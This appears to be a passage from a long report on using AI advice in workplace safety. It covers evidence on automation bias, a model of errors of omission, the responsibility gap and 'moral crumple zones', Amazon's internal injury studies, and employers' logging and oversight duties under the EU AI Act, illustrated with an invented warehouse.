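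In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. A citation is a good sign on average, because the system was right more often when its sources supported it, but citations also persuaded physicians to give up correct answers. The one-sentence explanations on the warehouse manager's list could have a similar effect, with less evidence behind them.

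Experience helps people catch wrong advice, but even very experienced people miss much of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

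Other results are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists who used the system usually spotted them, and they made fewer errors overall with it than without it. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four, and the three with much weaker evidence of bias, all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the others used paid online participants who had little reason to check anything. These results are somewhat reassuring for a manager who knows the warehouse well and would have to face an injured colleague.

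Errors are also more common in these experiments than in normal use. The Pakistani trial planted errors in half the cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. At that rate, the warehouse's weekly list of seven lines would contain about eight wrong lines a year (7 × 52 × 0.023), and the manager would read more than 40 good proposals for each bad one. It would be natural to check less carefully after so many good proposals, and experiments with frequent errors can't measure that effect.

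People sometimes make good advice worse, but that justifies removing the reviewer only if the AI is consistently better than the person, which nobody has shown for preventive decisions. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA draws a similar conclusion for medicine. In workplace safety, however, the Italian software missed things that a physician who knew the site included, and the warehouse software has no data on the pallets that block a driver's view.

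### The Competence Shadow

The medical trials mostly concern errors of commission. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a mathematical model of errors of omission in safety engineering. The "shadow" is everything an engineer fails to consider because an AI-written draft has narrowed their thinking.

Siddique measures the quality of an analysis by the share of real hazards it identifies. In the model, the software writes a draft and an engineer checks it for anything missing. Four effects make the engineer less able to find what the software missed.

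| Effect | What happens | Assumed share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The engineer thinks in the draft's categories | 0.8 |
| Attention | Most of the effort goes into checking the draft | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer drops some findings because the draft lacks them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Management allows less time because the draft took minutes | 0.6 |

Siddique assumes that the effects multiply, which leaves 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone now finds 0.10 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, of those that the software missed. If the software finds 65% of all hazards, the two together find:

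0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

So the engineer finds 85% of the hazards alone but only 68% with help. By the same formula, the software would have to find about 84% of hazards before this arrangement matched the engineer working alone. (The paper prints 74%, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

The result is much better if the engineer works first and the software then looks for gaps. The engineer still finds 85%. The software could find 65% of the remaining 15%, but Siddique assumes that the engineer's analysis steers it away from 30% of these and that the engineer rejects 30% of the ones it does find. The total is therefore 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.90.

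As Siddique states, these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real safety work. The comparison between 68% and 90% is also uneven, because it reduces the engineer's time only when the software goes first. Applying the same formulas with and without the time cut gives a different picture:

| Who works first | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer | 90% | 67% |

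Assessing the problem before seeing the AI's advice is a large advantage only if the engineer still has time to do it properly. An employer who buys the software to save 40% of the safety manager's hours would lose that advantage even if the engineer's assessment came first.

Siddique also considers having people and software work separately and then pooling their findings. The formula gives 88% with three engineers and 84% with one, which is about the same as the engineer alone.

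Two omissions limit the model's usefulness. It assumes that the engineer keeps every real hazard in the draft, and it doesn't count false hazards, so following bad advice does no harm in the model. It also leaves out the possibility that a draft reminds the engineer of a hazard it doesn't list.

The best order may also depend on the reviewer's experience. In the model, with full time and Siddique's other values, a beginner who would find only 40% of hazards alone finds 67% with the software if the software goes first, and 59% if the beginner does. This is consistent with the finding that engineering students found more hazards with ChatGPT. With an experienced safety manager, the pair does better in the model if the manager looks first.

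### Judging before seeing the advice

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of experiments on matching faces, found that people did much worse when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first and then get the AI's view as a second opinion. The warehouse manager could do this by walking the floor on Monday and writing down the worst places before opening the software's list.

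The medical evidence for judging before seeing the AI's advice is weaker than Siddique's model might suggest. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with clinicians. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, everyone answered first, but participants still gave up correct answers when a source seemed to contradict them. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have prevented some changes.

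Judging first also lets the decision record contain both judgments, so an investigator can see whether the advice changed the manager's mind. This takes perhaps an hour a week for seven proposals, but it would be unworkable for hundreds of alerts a day.

### Reasons, warnings and traffic lights

Requiring reviewers to justify an override may discourage them from making one, as Sterz and colleagues suspected. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The experiment used an annotation task and didn't test written reasons, but typing a reason also takes extra effort.

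Requiring people to justify their decisions might work by making them feel responsible. In the construction survey, respondents who scored higher on accountability were more likely to verify safety information. But the correlation was modest (0.36), and answers to the accountability questions were not consistent enough to form a reliable scale. The survey is therefore weak evidence for requiring every manager to write a justification.

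*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that general warnings did little to reduce errors when participants classified images by their share of dark and light cells. On the images where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants without a warning made errors 35% of the time, and those with a warning 32%. People who worked unaided made errors only 4% of the time. A banner that reads "AI can make mistakes" probably has a similarly small effect.

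A warning about the particular case seems to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a score and a traffic light derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

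The trial tested the parts together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. Running three more models on every suggestion also costs money, and the models can all miss the same thing. If all three missed the drug test for warehouse workers, the physician would see a green light next to an incomplete list, which could make errors of omission more likely. In the warehouse, a vendor could show how often proposals of the same kind had been wrong, but only if someone had kept count.

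Longer explanations are a poor way to help people catch wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Showing fewer alerts

Reviewers have more time for each alert if they get fewer. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes "death by data", where AI flags so many hazards that safety professionals can no longer prioritise them. One remedy is selective prediction, in which the system withholds its output when its confidence is low.

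*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports an experiment in which hospital clinicians avoided some of the harm from bad advice but missed more of the conditions they should have found. This resembles the choice between the warehouse's two alert settings, except that in the experiment the people as well as the software missed more.

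People may assume a crossing is safe because it isn't on the list. When glare or a blocked lens prevents the cameras from scoring a crossing, the screen should show it as "not assessed" rather than leave it off. This would add a few lines each week, and someone would have to go and check those crossings.

### Losing the ability to disagree

All these remedies depend on the reviewer knowing enough to spot a mistake. Relying on the software may erode that knowledge, and newcomers may never acquire it.

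In the second phase of the experiment with dark and light cells, participants classified images without the AI. Those who had followed its wrong advice tended to repeat its mistake. On the same kind of image, they made errors 24% of the time if they had received no warning and 15% if they had, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI. The warning had barely helped while the advice was on the screen, but it did reduce how often people repeated the mistake later. This is evidence that people can learn a machine's errors within one session. The experiment did not measure the loss of skill over several years, which is a different process.

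Much of the published concern about lost skill still rests on argument. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* discusses the risk that trainees might stop forming their own list of possible diagnoses, but the warnings it cites come from viewpoint and survey papers. In workplace safety, *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in Occupational Health & Safety, argues that firms may prevent more accidents with AI while weakening people's ability to keep a mistake from becoming fatal. This is believable, because a supervisor who has only ever responded to alerts may not know what to do when a forklift tips over and no alert appears.

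The concern is greatest for firms that plan to replace retiring safety staff partly with AI. Their remaining reviewers will have less experience, and in the mammogram experiment the inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often. Starting from the software's draft may help these reviewers produce better risk assessments now but leave them less capable as safety managers in five years.

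Regular practice without the tool is the obvious remedy, although there is little direct evidence that it preserves skill in safety work. Once a month, the warehouse manager could inspect one area without looking at its scores and rank its dangers. The software can keep running and sending alerts to the supervisors, so nobody loses protection during the exercise. The manager then compares this ranking with the software's and returns to the places where they differ. This takes perhaps half a day, and it would also reveal the bent rack. The occupational physician could do the same with a few workers' files before opening the software's judgments, and a new safety manager should probably do it every week for the first year.

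## Who answers for a decision an algorithm advised

Regular practice without the software can help a manager catch its mistakes, but some accidents will still happen. Suppose a forklift in the invented warehouse hits a packer at the crossing by the packing tables. Near misses had occurred there for weeks, but most scored just below the strict alert threshold, so the crossing never reached the safety manager's list. The vendor had delivered the software with that threshold, and the operations director had bought it without asking for error rates. A supervisor had let pallets pile up beside the crossing, and the driver was going a little too fast.

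People who ask who was responsible may mean any of four things, and the answers differ.

| Question | What the answer depends on | At the packing tables |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution: what helped bring the injury about? | Whether the injury would have happened without it | The threshold, the pallets, the driver's speed |
| Moral responsibility: whom is it fair to blame? | What people knew or should have known, and what they could have done | Perhaps the director, who never asked about errors |
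| Accountability: who must explain the decision and bear its consequences? | Whom the firm named, ideally beforehand | Possibly nobody |
| Legal liability: who must pay or face a penalty? | The law of the place | The employer or its insurer, and possibly the vendor |

Software belongs only in the first row. It can help cause an injury, but it can't owe anyone an explanation or bear a consequence.

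Legal liability can differ widely from blame. In May 2026 a chemical tank burst at a pulp and paper mill in the Pacific Northwest, and 11 employees died. Law360's *Mill Co. Says It's Immune To Suit Over Deadly Tank Collapse* reports that the company argues Washington's workers' compensation law bars a wrongful death suit. *Washington State's Exclusive Remedy Rule* (2026) explains that compensation is generally an employee's only legal remedy against the employer for a work injury, so the employee can't sue for negligence. A ruling for the company on this point would not settle whether someone at the mill should have acted sooner.

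### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form, which has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide and had suitable alternatives.
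2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control as long as the machine works as specified, because the manual explains what to expect. If the machine departs from its specification, the responsibility is the manufacturer's.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules. Its makers can't predict what it will do in a particular case, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. In a growing number of situations, people can't supervise the machine either, because it has better information, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
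5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that some harm will occur that nobody had enough control over to be justly held responsible for. In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

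The third premise doesn't fit the warehouse well. The warehouse's software changes only when the vendor installs a new version, so someone chose the version in use and could have tested it. Software that retrained itself every night on the warehouse's footage would be more like the lift.

The obvious answer to the fourth premise is to have an expert check the output and take responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, because that software is meant for places that have no expert, but the warehouse has one. If supervision costs more than the budget allows, someone chose that budget, so an employer who gives one supervisor the alerts from four warehouses can't claim that proper supervision was impossible.

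For workplace safety, the least convincing part of the argument is that responsibility requires control over the particular case. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts go wrong but thinks such statistics don't help assign responsibility. Yet prevention has always relied on this kind of knowledge. An employer who lets people walk across a busy forklift lane is responsible when someone is hit, even though no employer can predict which forklift will hit which packer. Similarly, an employer who knows roughly how many dangerous crossings the strict setting misses knows enough to be responsible for choosing it.

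A smaller gap remains. Nobody deserves blame if the vendor tested the software carefully, the employer measured its errors and the manager walked the floor, but a hazard that nobody could reasonably have noticed still injured someone. This already happens with ordinary technology, as in Matthias's example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm through nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society spreads such costs through taxes and insurance, and workers' compensation can do the same for the packer. The employer can still be accountable even if it did nothing wrong, because it can explain what it did to prevent the injury. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

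### Many hands and the nearest human

Several people had some control over what happened at the packing tables, but none had enough to stand out as responsible. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists the others as bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to establish what the key individuals were responsible for.

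In the warehouse, the vendor can point out that the customer was free to change the setting. The director can reply that the safety manager should have noticed the problem, and the manager can say that the crossing was never on the list. The supervisor can add that nobody had ever complained about the pallets. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't excuse any of them, because each could have reduced the danger regardless of what the others did. The director is no less at fault if the vendor was at fault too, because blame is not a fixed amount to share out.

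When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had only limited control over it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe, yet newspaper headlines blamed human error.

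In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, and this plane still had the old ones.

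Elish chose these cases to illustrate the concept, so they don't show how often it happens. They also concern public blame rather than legal liability. The Therac-25 accidents are a counterexample, because the press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on those accidents by the time they became public. The risk of blaming the wrong person is probably highest in the first few days, when reporters know who was at the controls but not how the system was designed.

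In the warehouse, the driver and the shift supervisor are the most likely crumple zones. The decision record could make the safety manager one too, because it names the manager but describes the threshold only as "the vendor's default". An investigator who starts from the record will therefore find the manager first. To prevent this, the firm should also record who accepted the threshold, who approved the staffing plan and who set the budget.

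The concept can also become an excuse. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident and made it worse. If a supervisor got a clear alert about the packing tables and had an hour and the authority to move the pallets, but took a long break instead, the supervisor deserves some of the blame. Blame depends on what the person knew, what they could have done and how much time they had. These factors largely match Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

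### The duty that stays with the employer

Under the Framework Directive, employers have a non-delegable duty to keep workers safe, which means they remain answerable for safety even after giving that work to someone else. In an August 2026 presentation, the safety office at Michigan Tech, an American university, applied the same principle to safety policies written by AI: "the employer still owns the mistake".

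The rule also makes practical sense because good design by the vendor can't replace the employer's own checks. Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023), in *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, argue that the safety of software that manages people depends on how a firm uses it as well as on its design. This applies especially to software that customers can configure or that learns. The warehouse's vendor can test its cameras thoroughly before selling them, but it can't know that someone will stack pallets beside the packing tables.

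Employers may object that the duty falls on the party that knows less about the software. A firm with twelve employees can hardly force a large vendor to disclose the software's error rates. But it can have someone watch a crossing for a few hours and compare the alerts with what happens, and it can avoid relying on the software for anything it hasn't checked. The vendor may still face product liability claims.

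The duty does less to solve the problem of many hands, because it belongs to the employer, which is usually a company. The company cannot pass the duty to the vendor, but its director, manager and supervisor can still blame one another.

### Whom workers blame

Few workplaces seem to have settled internally who is accountable when AI advises on safety. In September 2026 TRADESAFE, a US supplier of safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). The share of workplaces with such a policy may be higher, since some workers may not know that theirs has one.

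Among the 399 respondents who had some view of how their workplace produces safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them. The answers on whether anyone independently reviewed the AI's drafts varied greatly by role:

| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

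The safety professionals' figure is the most worrying, because they would normally do the reviewing. TRADESAFE's vice president suggested that leaders may believe a check takes place that workers don't see. That could explain the frontline workers' answers, but safety professionals should know whether there is a check. They may have a stricter idea of "independent" and might not count checking their own drafts. The survey didn't compare leaders and safety professionals within the same companies, and the article doesn't give the number of people in each role.

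Company disclosures also suggest that such policies are rare. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers almost 3,000 companies worldwide. According to Altiorem's summary of the report, 12.4% had a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% had a formal register of their AI models. These figures concern AI in general rather than safety documents, and some companies may have policies they don't disclose.

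TRADESAFE's survey also included an experiment in which respondents read about a safety procedure with a mistake that led to an injury. The survey randomly varied who had produced the procedure. The table shows how many respondents blamed company leadership or the safety department for the injury.

| Who produced the procedure | Blamed leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
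| A person | 49% |
| AI, with a review | 39% |

The survey assigned the versions at random, so differences in blame larger than chance would produce are due to how the procedure was described. If the 514 respondents were split evenly, each version had about 171 readers, and chance could easily produce a difference of about 10 percentage points between two groups. The 17-point difference between the unreviewed and reviewed AI drafts is therefore fairly good evidence that review reduces blame for leadership and the safety department. The 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human one could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people judge a firm more harshly for using AI.

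Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed AI draft, which seems to contradict Elish. But these respondents knew from the start that nobody had reviewed the draft, whereas people following news of a real accident often learn such things late. The split within the combined 56% also matters: 28% blamed the safety department, which may have had no time to review anything, and 28% blamed the leaders who decide how much time it gets.

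The survey can show how these workers assign blame in a short hypothetical case, but not who deserves the blame, who would be liable, or whether reviewed documents are safer. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in the attention of safety managers, and it doesn't explain in the article how it recruited respondents or whether they resemble US workers generally.

### When a firm refuses sound advice

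Firms can also reject good advice. Suppose the software had proposed moving the packing tables so that nobody needed to cross the lane. The safety manager agreed, but the site's general manager refused because the move would stop packing for two days in December. In January a forklift hits a packer at the crossing. There is no responsibility gap, because the general manager knew of the danger and could have removed it. The general manager's only defence is that the refusal was reasonable given what they knew, perhaps because a cheaper measure seemed likely to work as well.

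After an accident, people will argue about whether the advice was sound. A dispute over injuries in Amazon's US warehouses shows how this can go. The main source is the US Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a December 2024 report by the committee's majority staff under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. Amazon's own staff, not AI, produced the advice in question. (One team was called Core AI, but it consisted of economists, engineers and scientists.)

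Early in the pandemic, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. In 2020 the company started Project Soteria to find out why. Its analysts studied about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors. They linked injuries to the pace of work and to disciplinary warnings for slow workers, which Amazon had paused in March. They also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

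The analysts recommended continuing the pause in warnings and apparently also testing more flexible time off. Leaders rejected both. According to an internal report from August 2020, they wanted measures that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". When Amazon resumed the warnings in October 2020, it followed a later suggestion to apply them to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but it eventually returned to 5%.

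Around 2021, another internal study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among workers who pick items from shelves carried by robots. It proposed a limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398. Software would enforce the limit by making people take breaks. The study estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%, but this figure is doubtful. It is exactly the percentage by which picks would fall:

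(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

The estimate therefore seems to be based on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The same study found that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every 100 additional picks. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%, although the two figures may refer to different kinds of injury.

Amazon tried the software on a small scale and did not adopt the limit. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon called the intervention ineffective. But one of its witnesses had testified that technical problems kept the software from enforcing the limit, so the trial didn't show whether fewer picks would have prevented injuries.

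Amazon also calls Soteria flawed and inaccurate, and says it never used the project. It adds that its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries became faster. In 2022 the Core AI team analysed later Soteria data and found fewer injuries among faster workers. However, the team couldn't follow individuals over time, so some slow workers may have been slow because they were already hurt. The Senate staff didn't have the data to check either analysis.

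After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state vacated the safety regulator's citations against Amazon, including one for "willfully" putting workers at risk. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that an appeals board upheld the decision and that the regulator planned to appeal to a higher court. Amazon says the federal safety agency, OSHA, also withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations in a settlement.

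It remains unclear whether the analysts' advice was sound, but the evidence of why leaders refused it is better. The reason recorded in 2020 was productivity, and the criticism of Soteria's methods came two years later. That criticism therefore can't justify the leaders' decision, even if it is right and the advice they rejected was poor. They may have had other reasons that the documents don't record, because Amazon gave the committee no internal messages about the studies.

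### Whether to record refusals

Amazon's analysts wrote down their findings, and four years later Senate staff quoted them in a report attacking the company. A lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to commission such studies. Evidence that a firm knew of a danger can turn an ordinary violation into a willful one, and that knowledge is harder to prove if the firm never looked into the danger.

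Records can also help a firm's defence. Washington's regulator cited a construction company for a willful violation after a trench wall collapsed on an employee. According to TVW's *Interwest Construction, Inc. v. Washington State Dept. of Labor & Industries*, the company argued on appeal that a judge had improperly excluded its compliance manual from evidence. A written refusal to follow an AI's advice could help in the same way if it gives a good reason, since it shows that someone considered the danger and chose another measure.

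There seems to be no direct evidence on whether recording refusals improves decisions more than it deters firms from asking for advice. The answer probably depends largely on whether asking is voluntary. A firm can quietly cancel an internal study, but EU employers must assess risks in any case. The warehouse software also makes proposals every week without anyone asking. A general manager who dislikes having refusals on record would have to switch the software off or raise the threshold so that it makes fewer proposals. The firm should therefore record changes to the settings as carefully as refusals.

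Recording refusals also lets someone check the reasons for them, which are often predictions such as "It would slow us down." In 2021 one Amazon warehouse tested moving pickers to other tasks for at least a quarter of their shift. Their picking rate first fell from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. Muscle and joint disorders fell by half. The warehouse's general manager could likewise write down how much delay moving the packing tables would cause and set a date to reconsider.

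The firm should not count refusals in anyone's performance review. A manager who wants a low count could accept cheap proposals, such as more training, and refuse only the expensive ones that would remove a danger.

### Named roles in the warehouse

The warehouse could assign responsibility as follows before anything goes wrong. Each role needs a named person, and the contract should identify the one at the vendor.

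| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A product manager at the software company | The scoring method, the default setting, accurate error rates and notice of new versions | Reports of dangers that the software missed |
| Buyer | The operations director | Whether the software suits this site, what the contract guarantees and whether the firm consulted workers | Error rates before signing |
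| Threshold-setter | The company's head of safety | The alert setting, the reasons for it and what happens when nobody answers an alert | A regular sample of footage that the software did not flag |
| Reviewer | The site safety manager | The judgment on each weekly proposal, including whether a better measure exists | Time, access to footage and authority to reject proposals |
| Budget-holder | The site's general manager | Money, staffing, interruptions to work and every refusal of a measure that the safety manager requested | The request in writing, with the risk of refusing it |

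This division applies only within the firm and between the firm and its vendor. The employer still has the full duty to protect the packer, and a court need not follow the table.

The head of safety sets the threshold because the people who deal with alerts benefit from having fewer. In a small firm, one person may have to do both jobs. The workers' safety representative could then check the setting and a sample of missed crossings once a year.

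The safety manager answers for proposals only within the limits of their authority. If the safety manager asks for the packing tables to be moved and the general manager refuses, the general manager has to explain the refusal. Supervisors and drivers answer for their own actions, such as leaving pallets beside a crossing or driving too fast, but not for a threshold they had no say in.

This division of responsibility can fail when someone leaves. If the head of safety resigns in March and the new one starts in June, the software will keep using a threshold that nobody answers for. The general manager should take over the role in the meantime, and the new head of safety should confirm the threshold in writing or change it.

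## What the law requires employers to record, supervise and disclose

Few laws require a firm to record who is responsible for an alert threshold. In the EU, the most detailed duties to log, supervise and explain come from the AI Act, and most of them apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Many preventive tools are not in that class, so an employer first has to work out which of its tools are.

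### Which tools are high-risk

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. For people who already have a job, that list includes systems meant to do any of the following:

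- make decisions that affect the terms of their work, their promotion or their dismissal
- allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour

The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May 2026. They are not binding, and the final version may differ.

Software that scores crossings and proposes barriers is probably not high-risk, even though the warehouse's cameras film drivers at work. The draft excludes monitoring for health and safety reasons, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026). In a related example under biometrics, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies thermal cameras that detect people on railway tracks and alert the driver as not high-risk, because they detect that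 someone is there without identifying them.

The answer changes if the cameras grade drivers, because under the draft, as Faegre Drinker summarises it, a system is high-risk if its output systematically evaluates workers, even when their pay and hours stay the same. The provider's intended purpose normally decides whether a system is high-risk. But if the vendor sells the cameras for accident prevention and the warehouse starts using them for appraisals, Article 25 of the Act makes the warehouse the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it clearly specified, as a careful vendor will, that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

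Fitness-for-work advice is probably high-risk. The closest example in the draft is a tool that tests the eyesight of applicants for pilot jobs and determines which flights they may fly. That example concerns recruitment, but a tool that declares a current forklift driver unfit has a similar effect. The European Commission interprets "decision" to include cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the tool's output, much as the CJEU did in SCHUFA. Everyday choices, such as when someone takes lunch within a shift, do not count. Moving a driver to packing for one afternoon may be an everyday choice, but permanently taking the driver off forklifts is not.

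Article 6(3) exempts some tools that pose little risk, such as one that only checks a professional licence against an official register. A tool that checks whether a forklift certificate is still valid would probably qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes the automated evaluation of a person's health, so a fitness tool would not qualify.

A language model that drafts a risk assessment for the loading dock does not evaluate individual workers, so it is not normally in the high-risk class. Face recognition at the gate to a hazardous area is not remote biometric identification, because workers step up to the camera themselves.

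The Act also bans wearables and other systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems that rely on that exception are high-risk. The Act's recitals don't count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a headband that warns a tired driver. Software that infers distress from someone's voice is harder to classify.

| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
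|---|---|---|
| Cameras that score crossings | Not high-risk | They monitor for safety and evaluate places |
| The same cameras, used to grade drivers | High-risk; duties from 2 December 2027 | They evaluate individual behaviour |
| Fitness-for-work tool | High-risk; duties from 2 December 2027 | Its output helps determine what work a person may do |
| Language model drafting risk assessments | Not high-risk | It evaluates no individual |
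| AI brake on a forklift | Under machinery law, with AI rules due by 2 August 2028 | Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime |

### What a high-risk system requires

The dates in the table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of the four articles that matter most for traceability.

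| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Employer, as deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and inform workers |
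| 86 | Employer, as deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

The six-month minimum is short for a safety record. The warehouse manager ordered the barrier using scores from the week that ended on 4 October 2026. If the minimum applied to those scores, the firm could delete them in early April 2027, and someone investigating an accident at the end of that month would no longer have them. A suitable retention period may be longer, particularly for harm that develops slowly. However, data protection law can require the firm to delete personal data sooner.

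Article 14 governs the system's design, while Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer that gave one supervisor more outputs than anyone could check would struggle to show that it had supported that person. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use.

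The employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using a high-risk system at work. When an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the employer must tell those people too. So if the fitness tool flags a driver, the driver should already know that the tool exists.

Article 86 gives the driver a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the driver considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer would have to explain what the tool contributed and why the driver may no longer drive, but would not have to change the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not extend to product safety components.

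On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has existed since 2 August 2026, the general start date for its chapter. But the amendment postponed a separate chapter, which classifies systems as high-risk, until December 2027, and it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

An employer can explain only what its supplier discloses. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system built around another company's language model. The system's provider is responsible for compliance but may lack technical information from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. A fitness tool built on someone else's model would have the same problem, so the employer should ask about it before signing a contract.

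### Systems already on the market

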